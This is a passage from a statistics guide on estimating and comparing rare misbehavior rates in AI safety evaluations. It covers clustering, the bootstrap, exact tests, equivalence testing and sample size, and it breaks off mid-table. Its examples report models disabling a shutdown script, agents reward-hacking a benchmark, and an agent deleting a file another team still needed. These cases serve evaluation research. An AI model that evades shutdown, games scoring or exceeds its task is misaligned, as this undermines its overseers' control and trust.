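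Repeats are still useful at first. Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score in the same way, into differences between questions and noise within each question. In his example, the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly across questions from 0% to 100%, so the noise within questions is twice the variance between them. A second answer to each question reduces the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. For the rare behavior in the table, the noise is 17 times the variance between paraphrases. With about 17 runs per paraphrase, the two parts are equal, and more runs could at most halve the remaining variance.

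Running at temperature 0 does not avoid the problem. In Miller's example, where each question has only two possible answers, temperature 0 turns every success rate above 50% into certain success and every other rate into certain failure. This removes the noise within each question but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance for single answers stays the same, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

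Running each paraphrase once gives the most precise average, but it cannot show which wordings are dangerous or separate variation between paraphrases (τ) from sampling noise. A design with 50 paraphrases and 20 runs each still has three times the effective sample size of the original study. With 20 runs, a wording with a 14% rate has a 95% chance of producing the behavior at least once.

The formula assumes that the paraphrases are a random sample of the wordings the team cares about. If one person or language model writes them all, they may resemble one another more than real users' prompts do, in which case the study will underestimate τ. A partial remedy is to collect a large pool of paraphrases from several sources, remove any that change the meaning, and draw the test set at random from the rest.

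### Clustered standard errors

A team does not have to estimate ρ to get a correct standard error. If all clusters have the same number of runs, or the target rate weights clusters equally, it can calculate one rate per cluster and treat those rates as the data:

SE = s / √k

where s is the standard deviation of the k observed cluster rates. For the ten paraphrases, this is 4.32/√10 = 1.37 points. Sampling noise needs no separate term because it is already part of the spread.

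Miller recommends a more general version from the social sciences, which also works for a pooled average over clusters of different sizes. For each cluster, add up how far its marks lie above or below the overall average. Then square these sums, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the total number of runs n:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² )

Here s_ic is the mark of run i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average of all marks. The first paraphrase has 14 occurrences, 11 more than the average of 3, so its sum is 11. The other sums are 3, 1, −1, −1, −2, −2, −3, −3 and −3. The squares of all ten sums add up to 168, and √168/1,000 is 1.30 percentage points. This is slightly below 1.37 because the formula omits a correction for the number of clusters, k. Multiplying by √(k/(k − 1)) applies the correction.

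If runs in a cluster are no more alike than other runs, the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are all identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. Miller compared both standard errors on real results from Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE | Ordinary SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
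| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM translates each math problem into several languages, so the questions in each benchmark are clustered. The design effect is the square of the ratio between the standard error that accounts for clustering and the one that ignores it. After this adjustment, the 9,622 DROP questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones, while clustering hardly matters for RACE-H. These benchmarks test skill, and the ratio for a safety test could be higher or lower.

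When clusters are nested, the team should group runs by the broadest unit that its claim generalizes over. Suppose a study has 25 scenarios, four paraphrases of each and ten runs per paraphrase. For a claim about similar scenarios, the runs form 25 clusters of 40. Treating the 100 paraphrases as separate clusters would usually make the standard error too small, because the four paraphrases of a scenario share its task and story.

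### Resampling whole scenarios

The bootstrap can also account for clustering by resampling whole scenarios. In a study with 25 scenarios, each resample consists of 25 scenarios drawn with replacement, along with all of their runs. Resampling individual runs would ignore the clustering and give an interval about as narrow as the binomial one.

Bootstrapping over scenarios fails when the behavior is confined to a few of them. Suppose a model disables the script in 30 of 40 runs of one scenario and in no runs of the other 24 scenarios, for an average rate of 3%. A resample omits that one scenario with probability (24/25)^25 = 36%, which gives a rate of zero. The scenario appears once in another 38% of resamples, which gives 3%, and twice in 19%, which gives 6%. The 95% interval is therefore 0% to 9%.

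The lower limit of 0% is wrong for these scenarios, since the behavior did occur. The upper limit is also unreliable. If one in 25 scenarios in the wider population triggers the behavior, 36% of studies with 25 scenarios will include none that do. The bootstrap intervals in those studies will be 0% to 0%, so coverage cannot exceed 64%, however many runs each scenario gets.

In this situation, the count of affected scenarios is more informative than the 3% average, because the behavior appeared in 30 of 40 runs of one scenario and in none of the runs of the others. With 1 of 25 scenarios affected, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of similar scenarios that would show the behavior is 0.1% to 20%. The report should give this interval together with the run count for the affected scenario.

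### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

A statistical model of the clusters can answer questions that a standard error cannot, such as how likely the next paraphrase is to have a rate above 10%. The beta-binomial model assumes that each paraphrase's true rate comes from a Beta(a, b) distribution and that the runs with that paraphrase are independent. The average rate and the intraclass correlation determine both parameters:

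a + b = 1/ρ − 1  and  a = μ(a + b)

For the ten paraphrases, a is 0.52 and b is 16.7. In this distribution, about 42% of paraphrases have a true rate below 1% and about 7% have one above 10%. The model predicts that more than a third of paraphrases will show no occurrences in 100 runs, compared with only 5% if every paraphrase had a rate of 3%. In the observed data, three of the ten showed none.

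The fitted distribution also improves the estimates for individual paraphrases. It acts as a prior, so the estimate for a paraphrase with x occurrences in m runs is (x + a)/(m + a + b). This lowers the estimate for the worst wording from 14% to 12.4% and raises it for wordings with no occurrences from 0% to 0.4%. The correction is larger when there are fewer runs, so one occurrence in ten runs gives an estimate of 5.6% instead of 10%.

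A hierarchical model extends this idea to several levels. One common form for paraphrase j of scenario s is

ln[p_sj / (1 − p_sj)] = α + u_s + v_sj

The left side is the log-odds of the true rate, which, unlike the rate itself, has no upper or lower limit. The term α sets the typical level, u_s shifts a whole scenario up or down, and v_sj shifts one paraphrase within it. The model usually assumes that both shifts are normally distributed around zero, and software estimates their standard deviations. The team can use these estimates to decide whether its next thousand runs should go to new scenarios or new paraphrases. Another term can represent differences between trained models.

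The typical rate in such a model is lower than the average rate when the behavior is rare. If α corresponds to a rate of 1% and scenarios vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, the average rate over scenarios is 2.6%. A team that reports α, converted to a percentage, as the average would understate the rate by more than half. The team should instead average the predicted rates over the whole distribution of scenarios.

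These models make stronger assumptions than clustered standard errors. A beta distribution has a single smooth shape, but scenarios may fall into two groups, one that never triggers the behavior and one that often does. A simple check is to simulate data from the fitted model and compare the number of clusters without occurrences and the highest cluster rate with those in the real data.

### When there are few clusters

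All of these methods estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves, and a handful of clusters gives a poor estimate. For a simple average, the usual correction is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom:

| Clusters | Correct multiplier for 95% | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 88% |
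| 10 | 2.26 | 92% |
| 25 | 2.06 | 94% |

The table assumes clusters of equal size whose observed rates follow a normal distribution.

Training seeds are the hardest to account for because each additional observation requires training another model. Suppose a team trains three models with the same method but different seeds, runs each model 1,000 times, and observes rates of 2%, 3% and 7%. Pooling the runs gives 120 in 3,000, with a Wilson interval of 3.4% to 4.8%. That interval applies only to the average of these three models.

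For a claim about the training method, each of the three rates counts as one observation. Their standard deviation is 2.65 points, so the standard error is 2.65/√3 = 1.53 points. The multiplier of 4.30 gives an interval of 4% ± 6.6 points, or −2.6% to 10.6%. Even cut off at zero, this interval is more than seven times as wide as the pooled interval. If the team had trained ten models, made 300 runs with each and found the same underlying spread, the margin would be about 2.0 points.

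A hierarchical model has the same limit. If the true rates were normally distributed and the runs added little noise, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between the three language models would be 1.4 to 17 percentage points. A Bayesian version therefore depends heavily on the prior for that standard deviation. Versions without a prior sometimes estimate it as zero, and the analysis then treats all runs as independent. With so few language models, it is most useful to publish the rate for each one.

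For the ten paraphrases, the t interval is 3% ± 3.1 points, or −0.1% to 6.1%. To avoid the negative limit, the team can use the Wilson formula with an effective sample size. It first multiplies the effective sample size of 155 by (1.96/2.26)² to allow for having only ten clusters, which gives about 117. With an observed rate of 3%, the interval is then 1.1% to 7.9%. The ordinary Wilson interval for 30 occurrences in 1,000 independent runs would be 2.1% to 4.3%.

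This Python code calculates the clustered standard error, the t interval and a bootstrap interval that resamples whole paraphrases:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import t

rates = np.array([14, 6, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0]) / 100
k = len(rates)
mean = rates.mean()
se = rates.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(k)
margin = t.ppf(0.975, k - 1) * se
print(mean, se, mean - margin, mean + margin)

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
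resampled = rng.choice(rates, size=(10_000, k)).mean(axis=1)
print(np.percentile(resampled, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

The bootstrap interval is about 1% to 6%. It stays above zero, but it is narrower than the t interval because it does not adjust for the small number of clusters.

### Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. The tracker defines the score as the "share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios," so each scenario appears to count equally.

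Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a score of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, "with each variant repeated five times." In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

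The reported scores don't fit a total of 125 runs per model, with five runs in each of 25 equally weighted scenarios. Every score would then be a multiple of 0.8%, but 4.1% is not, and neither is the 1.1% that Gray Swan lists for GPT-6.2 Sol. Some scenarios may have several variants, or some runs may have dropped out. The tracker's overview page gives neither a run total nor an interval, and Faisal does not explain how the interval was calculated.

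The interval of 1.2% to 7.8% is asymmetrical around 4.1%, so it isn't a Wald interval. It also isn't a Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval for independent runs, because one with a lower limit of 1.2% would have an upper limit above 9%. Resampling whole scenarios could produce this interval, although other methods could too. If Gray Swan resampled scenarios and took the middle 95% of the results, Opus 5.5 must have cheated in at least four scenarios. If it had cheated in only three, more than 2.5% of resamples would contain no cheating, and the lower limit would be zero.

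The interval is about as wide as a Wald interval from 140 independent runs, so the effective sample size is roughly 140, though the actual number of runs could be much larger. Repeating the same 25 scenarios more times might narrow the interval only slightly.

Even an interval based on 25 scenarios may be too narrow, because scenarios that share an environment may have similar outcomes. For a claim about new environments, the clusters would be the 11 environments. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its results by model and environment, which would let readers see whether a model's cheating is concentrated in one environment. Such concentration matters most for the lowest scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from a 20% rate in one scenario and zero in the other 24, or from small rates in many scenarios. In the first case, a slightly different choice of scenarios could have given a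 score of zero.

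## Testing whether two models or conditions differ

The shutdown replication did not determine whether chance could explain the difference between 15 bypasses in 100 runs at BlueDot (95% Wilson interval 9.3% to 23.3%) and 234 in 1,000 at Palisade (20.9% to 26.1%). The intervals overlap, but overlap alone does not show whether the underlying rates differ.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The variances of two independent rates add, so the standard error of their difference is

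SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If both rates have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large. The difference is then significant at the 0.05 level when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.77 standard errors of a single rate. The two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference exceeds 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 of those standard errors. A difference between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

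If a behavior occurs in 3 of 100 runs under one condition and 11 of 100 under another, the Wilson intervals (1.0% to 8.5% and 6.3% to 18.6%) overlap, yet every test described below gives a p-value under 0.05. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* (Nicholls, 2016) reports informal polls in which a large majority of scientists, shown a chart of similarly overlapping intervals, wrongly called the two results statistically equivalent.

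If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is usually significant. In *Inference by eye*, Cumming (2008) puts p at about 0.01 when two intervals just touch, and finds that they can overlap by about half the length of one arm before p reaches 0.05. In the simulations of *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlapped came closest to a 5% test. These rules are useful for reading a chart quickly, but a claim that two models or conditions differ needs a direct test.

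### The pooled z-test

The simplest test starts from the null hypothesis that both conditions have the same true rate. The best estimate of that shared rate pools all the runs:

p̄ = (k₁ + k₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) / √( p̄(1 − p̄) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

For the shutdown results, the pooled rate p̄ is 249/1,100 = 22.6%. The difference is 8.4 percentage points and its standard error is 4.39, so z = 1.91 and p = 0.056.

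A common variant, which Miller gives for comparing two published scores, uses each condition's own standard error instead of the pooled one. Here it yields z = 2.20 and p = 0.028, which would count as significant. The two versions disagree because BlueDot's batch is small and has the lower rate. Its own standard error is 3.6 points, but if the true rate were 22.6%, as the null hypothesis implies, 100 runs would have a standard error of 4.2 points. The pooled version is therefore the better test of whether the rates are equal, and Fisher's exact test, described next, also gives p of about 0.06.

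So the data are only weak evidence that the rates differ. They also do not show that the rates are similar, since Palisade's true rate could plausibly be almost 15 points higher than BlueDot's.

All of these tests assume independent runs. When runs share scenarios, the comparison needs clustered standard errors or the paired analysis below.

### Six p-values for the same counts

With few occurrences, the choice of test matters more. Suppose one model disables the shutdown script in 2 of 100 runs and another in 8 of 100:

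| Test | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| z-test, separate standard errors | 0.049 |
| z-test, pooled | 0.052 |
| Barnard's test | 0.056 |
| Fisher's test with mid-p correction | 0.060 |
| Boschloo's test | 0.077 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.101 |

**Fisher's exact test** treats the total of 10 occurrences as fixed. If those 10 had landed at random among the 200 runs, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 8 would happen 10.1% of the time. The calculation is exact, but a fixed total allows only a few p-values. A split of 2 and 8 gives 0.10, a split of 1 and 9 gives 0.018, and no p-value between them is possible. With 10 occurrences, a threshold of 0.05 is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 0.018.

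Fisher's exact test treats the total number of runs showing the behavior as fixed in advance, but real experiments don't fix it. SciPy's *Fisher’s exact test* page warns that the test is conservative for this reason, while *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* traces the problem mainly to the small number of possible outcomes. The effect is severe for rare behaviors. If both models had a true rate of 3%, Fisher's test would find a false difference in about 1% of studies with 100 runs per model, and the pooled z-test in about 4.5%. Because Fisher's test stays so far below the permitted 5%, it also misses more real differences.

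**The mid-p correction** counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value to 0.060. The test's false-positive rate can then exceed the chosen significance level, though seldom by much.

**Barnard's and Boschloo's tests** do not fix the total, and statisticians call them unconditional. They work in three steps:

1. List every pair of counts that two batches of 100 runs could produce, and rank the pairs by how strongly they suggest a difference. Barnard's test, in its usual form, ranks them by the pooled z, and Boschloo's by Fisher's p-value.
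2. Assume a shared true rate, and add up the probabilities of all pairs that rank at least as high as the observed one.
3. Repeat this for every possible shared rate, and report the largest sum as the p-value.

The third step guarantees at most 5% false positives whatever the shared rate is, but it can be more conservative than necessary. For 2 against 8, Boschloo's maximum occurs near a shared rate of 50%, which is incompatible with the data. At a shared rate of 5%, the sum would be only 0.052. Berger and Boos proposed taking the maximum only over a very wide confidence interval for the shared rate and adding a tiny penalty to the p-value. In an example from *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018), this lowers the p-value of an unconditional test from 0.082 to 0.0499.

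The choice of test can change a published conclusion. *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) discusses a trial of epinephrine for children in cardiac arrest. After 24 hours, 7 of 34 children on the standard dose were alive, compared with 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's test gives p = 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, while its mid-p version gives 0.030 and an unconditional test gives 0.028.

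Boschloo's test is a sensible default for low counts because it keeps the same guarantee as Fisher's test and never gives a larger p-value. A team should name its chosen test in its written plan and state whether it is one-sided or two-sided. Lydersen shows a standard software printout for 59 patients in which the two-sided p-values range from 0.024 to 0.090, so choosing a test after seeing them could decide the conclusion.

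### How large the difference is

A p-value does not show whether a difference is large enough to matter. The risk difference, which is one rate minus the other, does. Its Wald interval has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single rate. Newcombe's interval instead combines the two Wilson intervals. If these run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, and d = p̂₁ − p̂₂, then

lower limit = d − √( (p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)² )

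upper limit = d + √( (u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)² )

For rates of 8% and 2%, the Wilson intervals are 4.1% to 15.0% and 0.6% to 7.0%. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a Newcombe interval of −0.3 to 13.1 points. Fagerland and colleagues prefer this interval for moderate and large samples because it performs slightly better than the alternatives when rates are near 0% or 100%. They consider it acceptable at such rates with at least about 40 observations per group.

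The same formula applied to three comparisons from this case gives:

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% Newcombe interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8/100 against 2/100 | 6.0 | −0.3 to 13.1 |
| Palisade 234/1,000 against BlueDot 15/100 | 8.4 | −0.3 to 14.7 |
| BlueDot's original prompt 15/100 against clarified prompt 0/100 | 15.0 | 8.2 to 23.3 |

Only the last row shows a clear difference. Even Fisher's test gives it a p-value of about 0.00003.

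Headlines usually prefer the risk ratio, which is one rate divided by the other. The simplest interval for it, the Katz log interval, works on the logarithm:

ln(p̂₁/p̂₂) ± 1.96 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂ − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂)

If one model misbehaves 8 times and another misbehaves twice in the same number of trials, the ratio of their rates is 4 and the interval is 0.87 to 18.4. The Koopman interval, which Fagerland and colleagues recommend but which requires software to compute, is 0.99 to about 16. The model with 8 cases might therefore misbehave no more often than the other, or about sixteen times as often.

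The estimate "four times as often" is fragile because it depends heavily on the two occurrences in the denominator, which account for about four fifths of the variance in the formula. One occurrence fewer would have made the ratio 8, and one more would have made it 2.7. If the first model's true rate is 2%, 40% of studies with 100 runs would find one occurrence or none, and the ratio is undefined if there are none. If the same rates came from 20 and 80 occurrences in 1,000 runs each, the interval would be 2.5 to 6.5, which would support a claim that the second model misbehaves at least twice as often.

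A report should therefore put the counts and the risk difference next to any ratio: "The behavior occurred in 8 of 100 runs with model B and 2 of 100 with model A, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval: −0.3 to 13.1)." Some papers instead use the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds, p/(1 − p), by the other's. At low rates the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. In this example, the odds ratio is 4.3 and the risk ratio is 4.0.

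Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison for small samples. In their simulations, normal-approximation intervals for a difference contained the true value too rarely, and intervals based on Fisher's test were too wide. The Bayesian version draws a few thousand values from each model's posterior and subtracts them pair by pair, which also gives the probability that one rate is higher than the other. With uniform priors, that probability is about 97% for 8 against 2. This is compatible with a two-sided p-value just above 0.05, because the p-value measures something different, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two rates were equal. The 97% also depends on the priors.

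In Python, SciPy and the statsmodels library calculate the test and both intervals:

```python
from scipy.stats import boschloo_exact
from statsmodels.stats.proportion import confint_proportions_2indep as ci

k1, n1, k2, n2 = 8, 100, 2, 100
table = [[k1, k2], [n1 - k1, n2 - k2]]   # one column per model
print(boschloo_exact(table).pvalue)
print(ci(k1, n1, k2, n2, compare="diff", method="newcomb"))
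print(ci(k1, n1, k2, n2, compare="ratio", method="score"))
```

### When both models face the same scenarios

Some scenarios provoke a behavior more than others, whichever model is running. If two models face the same scenarios, subtracting their rates within each one removes this shared variation. Suppose each model makes 500 runs in each of six scenarios:

| Scenario | Model A | Model B | Difference (points) |
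|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3% | 5% | +2 |
| File backup | 0% | 1% | +1 |
| Log analysis | 15% | 20% | +5 |
| Travel booking | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Code review | 2% | 5% | +3 |
| Email triage | 4% | 5% | +1 |
| Average | 4% | 6% | +2 |

An unpaired analysis for scenarios of this kind compares two sets of six widely scattered rates. The standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, and the 95% interval is −6.3 to 10.3 points. The paired analysis treats the six differences as the data. Their standard deviation is 1.79 points, so the standard error is 1.79/√6 = 0.73 points. With the multiplier of 2.57 for six observations, the 95% interval is 0.1 to 3.9 points. The paired interval, calculated from the same runs, is less than a quarter as wide and excludes zero.

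The gain depends on the correlation r between the two models' scores across scenarios:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

In the table, the correlation r is 0.99. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller gives the reduction as one third in a worked example, but his formula gives one half. He calls the gain "free" because it needs no extra runs, and he recommends publishing the correlation with each paired difference.

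For rare behavior, the gain from pairing by scenario can be close to nothing if each scenario gets only one run. In the earlier paraphrase study, the average rate was 3%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between paraphrases. If two models had identical true rates on every paraphrase, the correlation between their observed rates would be only 0.055 with one run per paraphrase, because nearly all the variation would be sampling noise, which the models do not share. The correlation would be 0.54 with 20 runs and 0.85 with 100. Pairing therefore helps when each scenario has enough runs to tell whether it is a risky one.

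With a single run per scenario, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It ignores every scenario in which the two models behaved alike. If b scenarios show the behavior only in the first model and c only in the second, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose the 2 and 8 occurrences came from 100 scenarios with one run of each model. The result depends on how many scenarios set off both models:

| Both models | Only A | Only B | McNemar z-test | Mid-p | Exact |
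|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

If one model's occurrences were unrelated to the other's, there would be an 85% chance that no scenario triggered the behavior in both, and the paired z-test would then do no better than the unpaired one. Pairing helps here only if the same scenarios tend to trigger it in both models.

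The exact version of McNemar's test is conservative for the same reason as Fisher's. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and true rates, with a permitted rate of 5%. The exact test averaged 2.0%. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The z-test exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never went above 5.4%. They recommend the mid-p version for general use and advise against reporting the exact one.

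### "No significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

A large p-value can come from equal rates or from too few runs. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* discusses an earlier paper that rewrote 100 school math problems with new names and numbers, and reported that language models did worse on the new versions. Separate Fisher tests found a significant difference for only 4 of the 25 models, and one of those 4 had improved. The other 21 results do not show that those models' performance was unchanged. When the post analyzed largely unrelated models together in groups of seven, p was 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest, which is some evidence of a general decline.

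This matters for safety because teams often want to claim that nothing got worse, for example after a model update. If "no significant difference" counts as success, a team can succeed by making very few runs. A study's power, the probability that it detects a real difference, depends on the number of runs.

In an equivalence test, the team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true rates differ by at least that margin, so the team needs evidence to conclude that the difference is smaller. It runs two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, one for each direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

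Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points:

| Old version | New version | Difference (points) | 90% Newcombe interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/100 | 3/100 | 0.0 | −4.6 to 4.6 | Not shown |
| 30/1,000 | 33/1,000 | 0.3 | −1.0 to 1.6 | Yes |

The first pair has identical observed rates and a p-value of 1 in an ordinary test, but the data are still consistent with an increase of 4 points, which would more than double the rate. The second pair has slightly different rates but shows equivalence.

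A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version of an equivalence test. It checks only whether the new rate could be higher by the margin or more, so only the upper limit matters. This is usually the right test for an update, because a drop in misbehavior is not a concern. For a high-stakes decision, a team can use the upper limit of the 95% interval rather than the 90% interval, which lowers the risk of wrongly passing a worse model from 5% to 2.5%.

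A team needs to justify its margin and state it in the written plan. If the rate is 3%, a margin of 2 percentage points accepts an increase to just under 5%, or almost two thirds more incidents. A team that finds this unacceptable needs a smaller margin and many more runs. If it sets the margin after seeing the interval, it can make almost any result pass. For example, the 90% interval for the difference between BlueDot's and Palisade's rates is 1.3 to 13.8 points, so the rates count as equivalent only with a margin of about 14 points, which is nearly as large as BlueDot's rate.

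A difference can also be significant and lie within the margin. If the behavior occurs in 300 of 10,000 runs in one condition and 360 of 10,000 in the other, the pooled z-test gives p = 0.018, and the 90% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 1.0 points. The second rate is almost certainly higher, but by less than the 2 points the team had decided would matter.

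## Choosing how many runs a claim of difference needs

Suppose a change to the system prompt doubles the rate at which a model disables the shutdown script, from 2% to 4%. A study with 100 runs per condition has only an 11% chance of finding a significant difference. That chance is the study's power, and a team can calculate it before starting the runs.

### The sample-size formula

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates, d the difference between them and n the number of runs per condition. The observed difference varies around d with a standard error of

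SE = √(V / n), where V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. The team also wants 80% of studies to pass this threshold. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold has to be 0.84 standard errors below d. The true difference must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting d = 2.80 × √(V/n) and solving for n gives

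n = 7.85 × V / d²

For rates of 2% and 4%, V is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058 and d² is 0.0004, so n = 7.85 × V/d² is about 1,140 runs per condition. The factor 7.85, which is 2.80 squared, rises to 10.5 for 90% power and falls to 6.18 for a one-sided test with 80% power.

| True rates | Runs per condition | Expected occurrences | Runs per condition with Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 | 23 and 47 | 5,060 |
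| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 23 and 46 | 2,510 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 | 8 and 23 | 870 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 76 and 115 | 4,000 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 23 and 46 | 1,240 |
| 2% and 10% | 130 | 3 and 13 | 160 |
| 3% and 6% | 750 | 22 and 45 | 810 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 22 and 43 | 470 |

Exact tests need somewhat more runs because they are conservative. The last column uses a standard correction that adds roughly 2/d runs per condition. Boschloo's test needs fewer runs than Fisher's, but often still more than the formula gives.

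Detecting a doubling of any low rate takes enough runs to expect about 23 occurrences in the condition with the lower rate. Smaller increases take many more runs to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% takes more than three times as many as a rise from 2% to 4%.

Public safety benchmarks often fall short of these numbers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for a suite with 250 prompts to 59.3% for one with 2,100. The widely used AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had a power of 22.6%. These figures are consistent with a one-sided test; with a two-sided test, AdvBench's power would be about 15%.

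### Which difference to plan for

The formula uses a difference that is not yet known. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn against estimating it from a small pilot study, because pilots that look interesting tend to overstate the effect. Suppose a pilot finds 2 occurrences in 100 runs under one condition and 8 in 100 under the other. Planning for rates of 2% and 8% gives about 200 runs per condition. If the true rates are 2% and 4%, a study of that size has only 22% power.

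Expecting a large effect can also lead researchers to plan samples that are too small. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that eight had assumed a treatment would double the median survival or disease-free time, and so planned for only 30 to 50 patients per treatment.

It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a company would withdraw a prompt that raised the rate from 2% to 4%, its study should have enough runs to detect that increase. Gelman and Carlin object that a difference chosen this way may also be larger than the true one. The study will then probably miss the true difference, but that difference would be too small to change the company's decision.

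Standardized effect sizes can hide how large a change in rate a study is able to detect. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) planned to compare how often a language model responded properly to risky conversations with and without an added safety layer. It set a minimum effect of h = 0.20 and calculated that a paired test with 80% power would need 197 conversations per model. Depending on the starting rate, an h of 0.20 could be a rise from 50% to 60% or from 3% to 7.3%.

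The number of pairs that McNemar's test needs also depends on how often the two conditions disagree. For rates of 3% and 7.3%, about 180 pairs are enough if every disagreement goes in the same direction. If occurrences in the two conditions are unrelated, the test needs about 410.

### What 100 runs can detect, and when 25 are enough

Solving the formula for d gives the smallest difference that a study with a fixed budget can reliably detect:

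d = 2.80 × √(V / n)

V depends on the second rate, so the equation is easiest to solve by trying values of that rate until the two sides agree. With 100 runs per condition and a base rate of 2%, the smallest rise the study can reliably detect is to about 12%. A non-significant result from such a study therefore does not rule out a doubling or tripling of the rate.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) suggests making this calculation before running an evaluation, since it may show that the evaluation is not worth running.

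Few runs are enough to show a large difference. In one chess experiment, the behavior occurred in 20 of 20 runs under one condition and 0 of 5 under another. Fisher's exact test gives p = 1/53,130, or about 0.00002.

The formula is unreliable for such small studies. For true rates of 10% and 90%, it gives three runs per condition, but Fisher's test can't reach p = 0.05 with three against three. The test's power is 74% with five runs per condition, falls to 66% with six and rises to 84% with seven. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) gives a similar example, in which adding one observation to a group of four lowers the power. Teams planning very small studies should therefore calculate the power of the exact test at several sample sizes.

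### Single rates, shared scenarios and claims of no increase

To estimate a single rate p to within an absolute margin m, the earlier planning formula becomes

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a rate of 3% with a margin of error of one percentage point takes about 1,100 runs. For a rate of 1%, McGrath and Burke require coverage within one percentage point of 95% and a margin of error no larger than half the rate. They calculate that this takes 2,600 runs with the Wilson interval, 8,000 with the Wald interval and 10,000 with the Clopper–Pearson interval. Clopper–Pearson takes the most because its coverage stays too high until the number of runs is larger.

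These formulas assume independent runs. For clustered runs, the team multiplies the result by the design effect. With 20 runs per paraphrase and the earlier correlation of 0.055, the design effect is 2.05, so detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 4% takes about 2,330 runs per condition, spread over 117 paraphrases. With 100 runs per paraphrase, it takes about 7,300 runs per condition.

When both models face the same scenarios, the team can use a paired formula that Miller derives. The number of scenarios is

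n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / d²

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference across scenarios, σ² is the average noise variance of a single run, and K is the number of runs per scenario. Suppose model A has an average rate of 2% with a standard deviation of 3 points across scenarios, model B has 4% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 3 points. The noise variances are then 0.0187 and 0.0368:

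| Runs per scenario with each model | Scenarios needed | Total runs per model |
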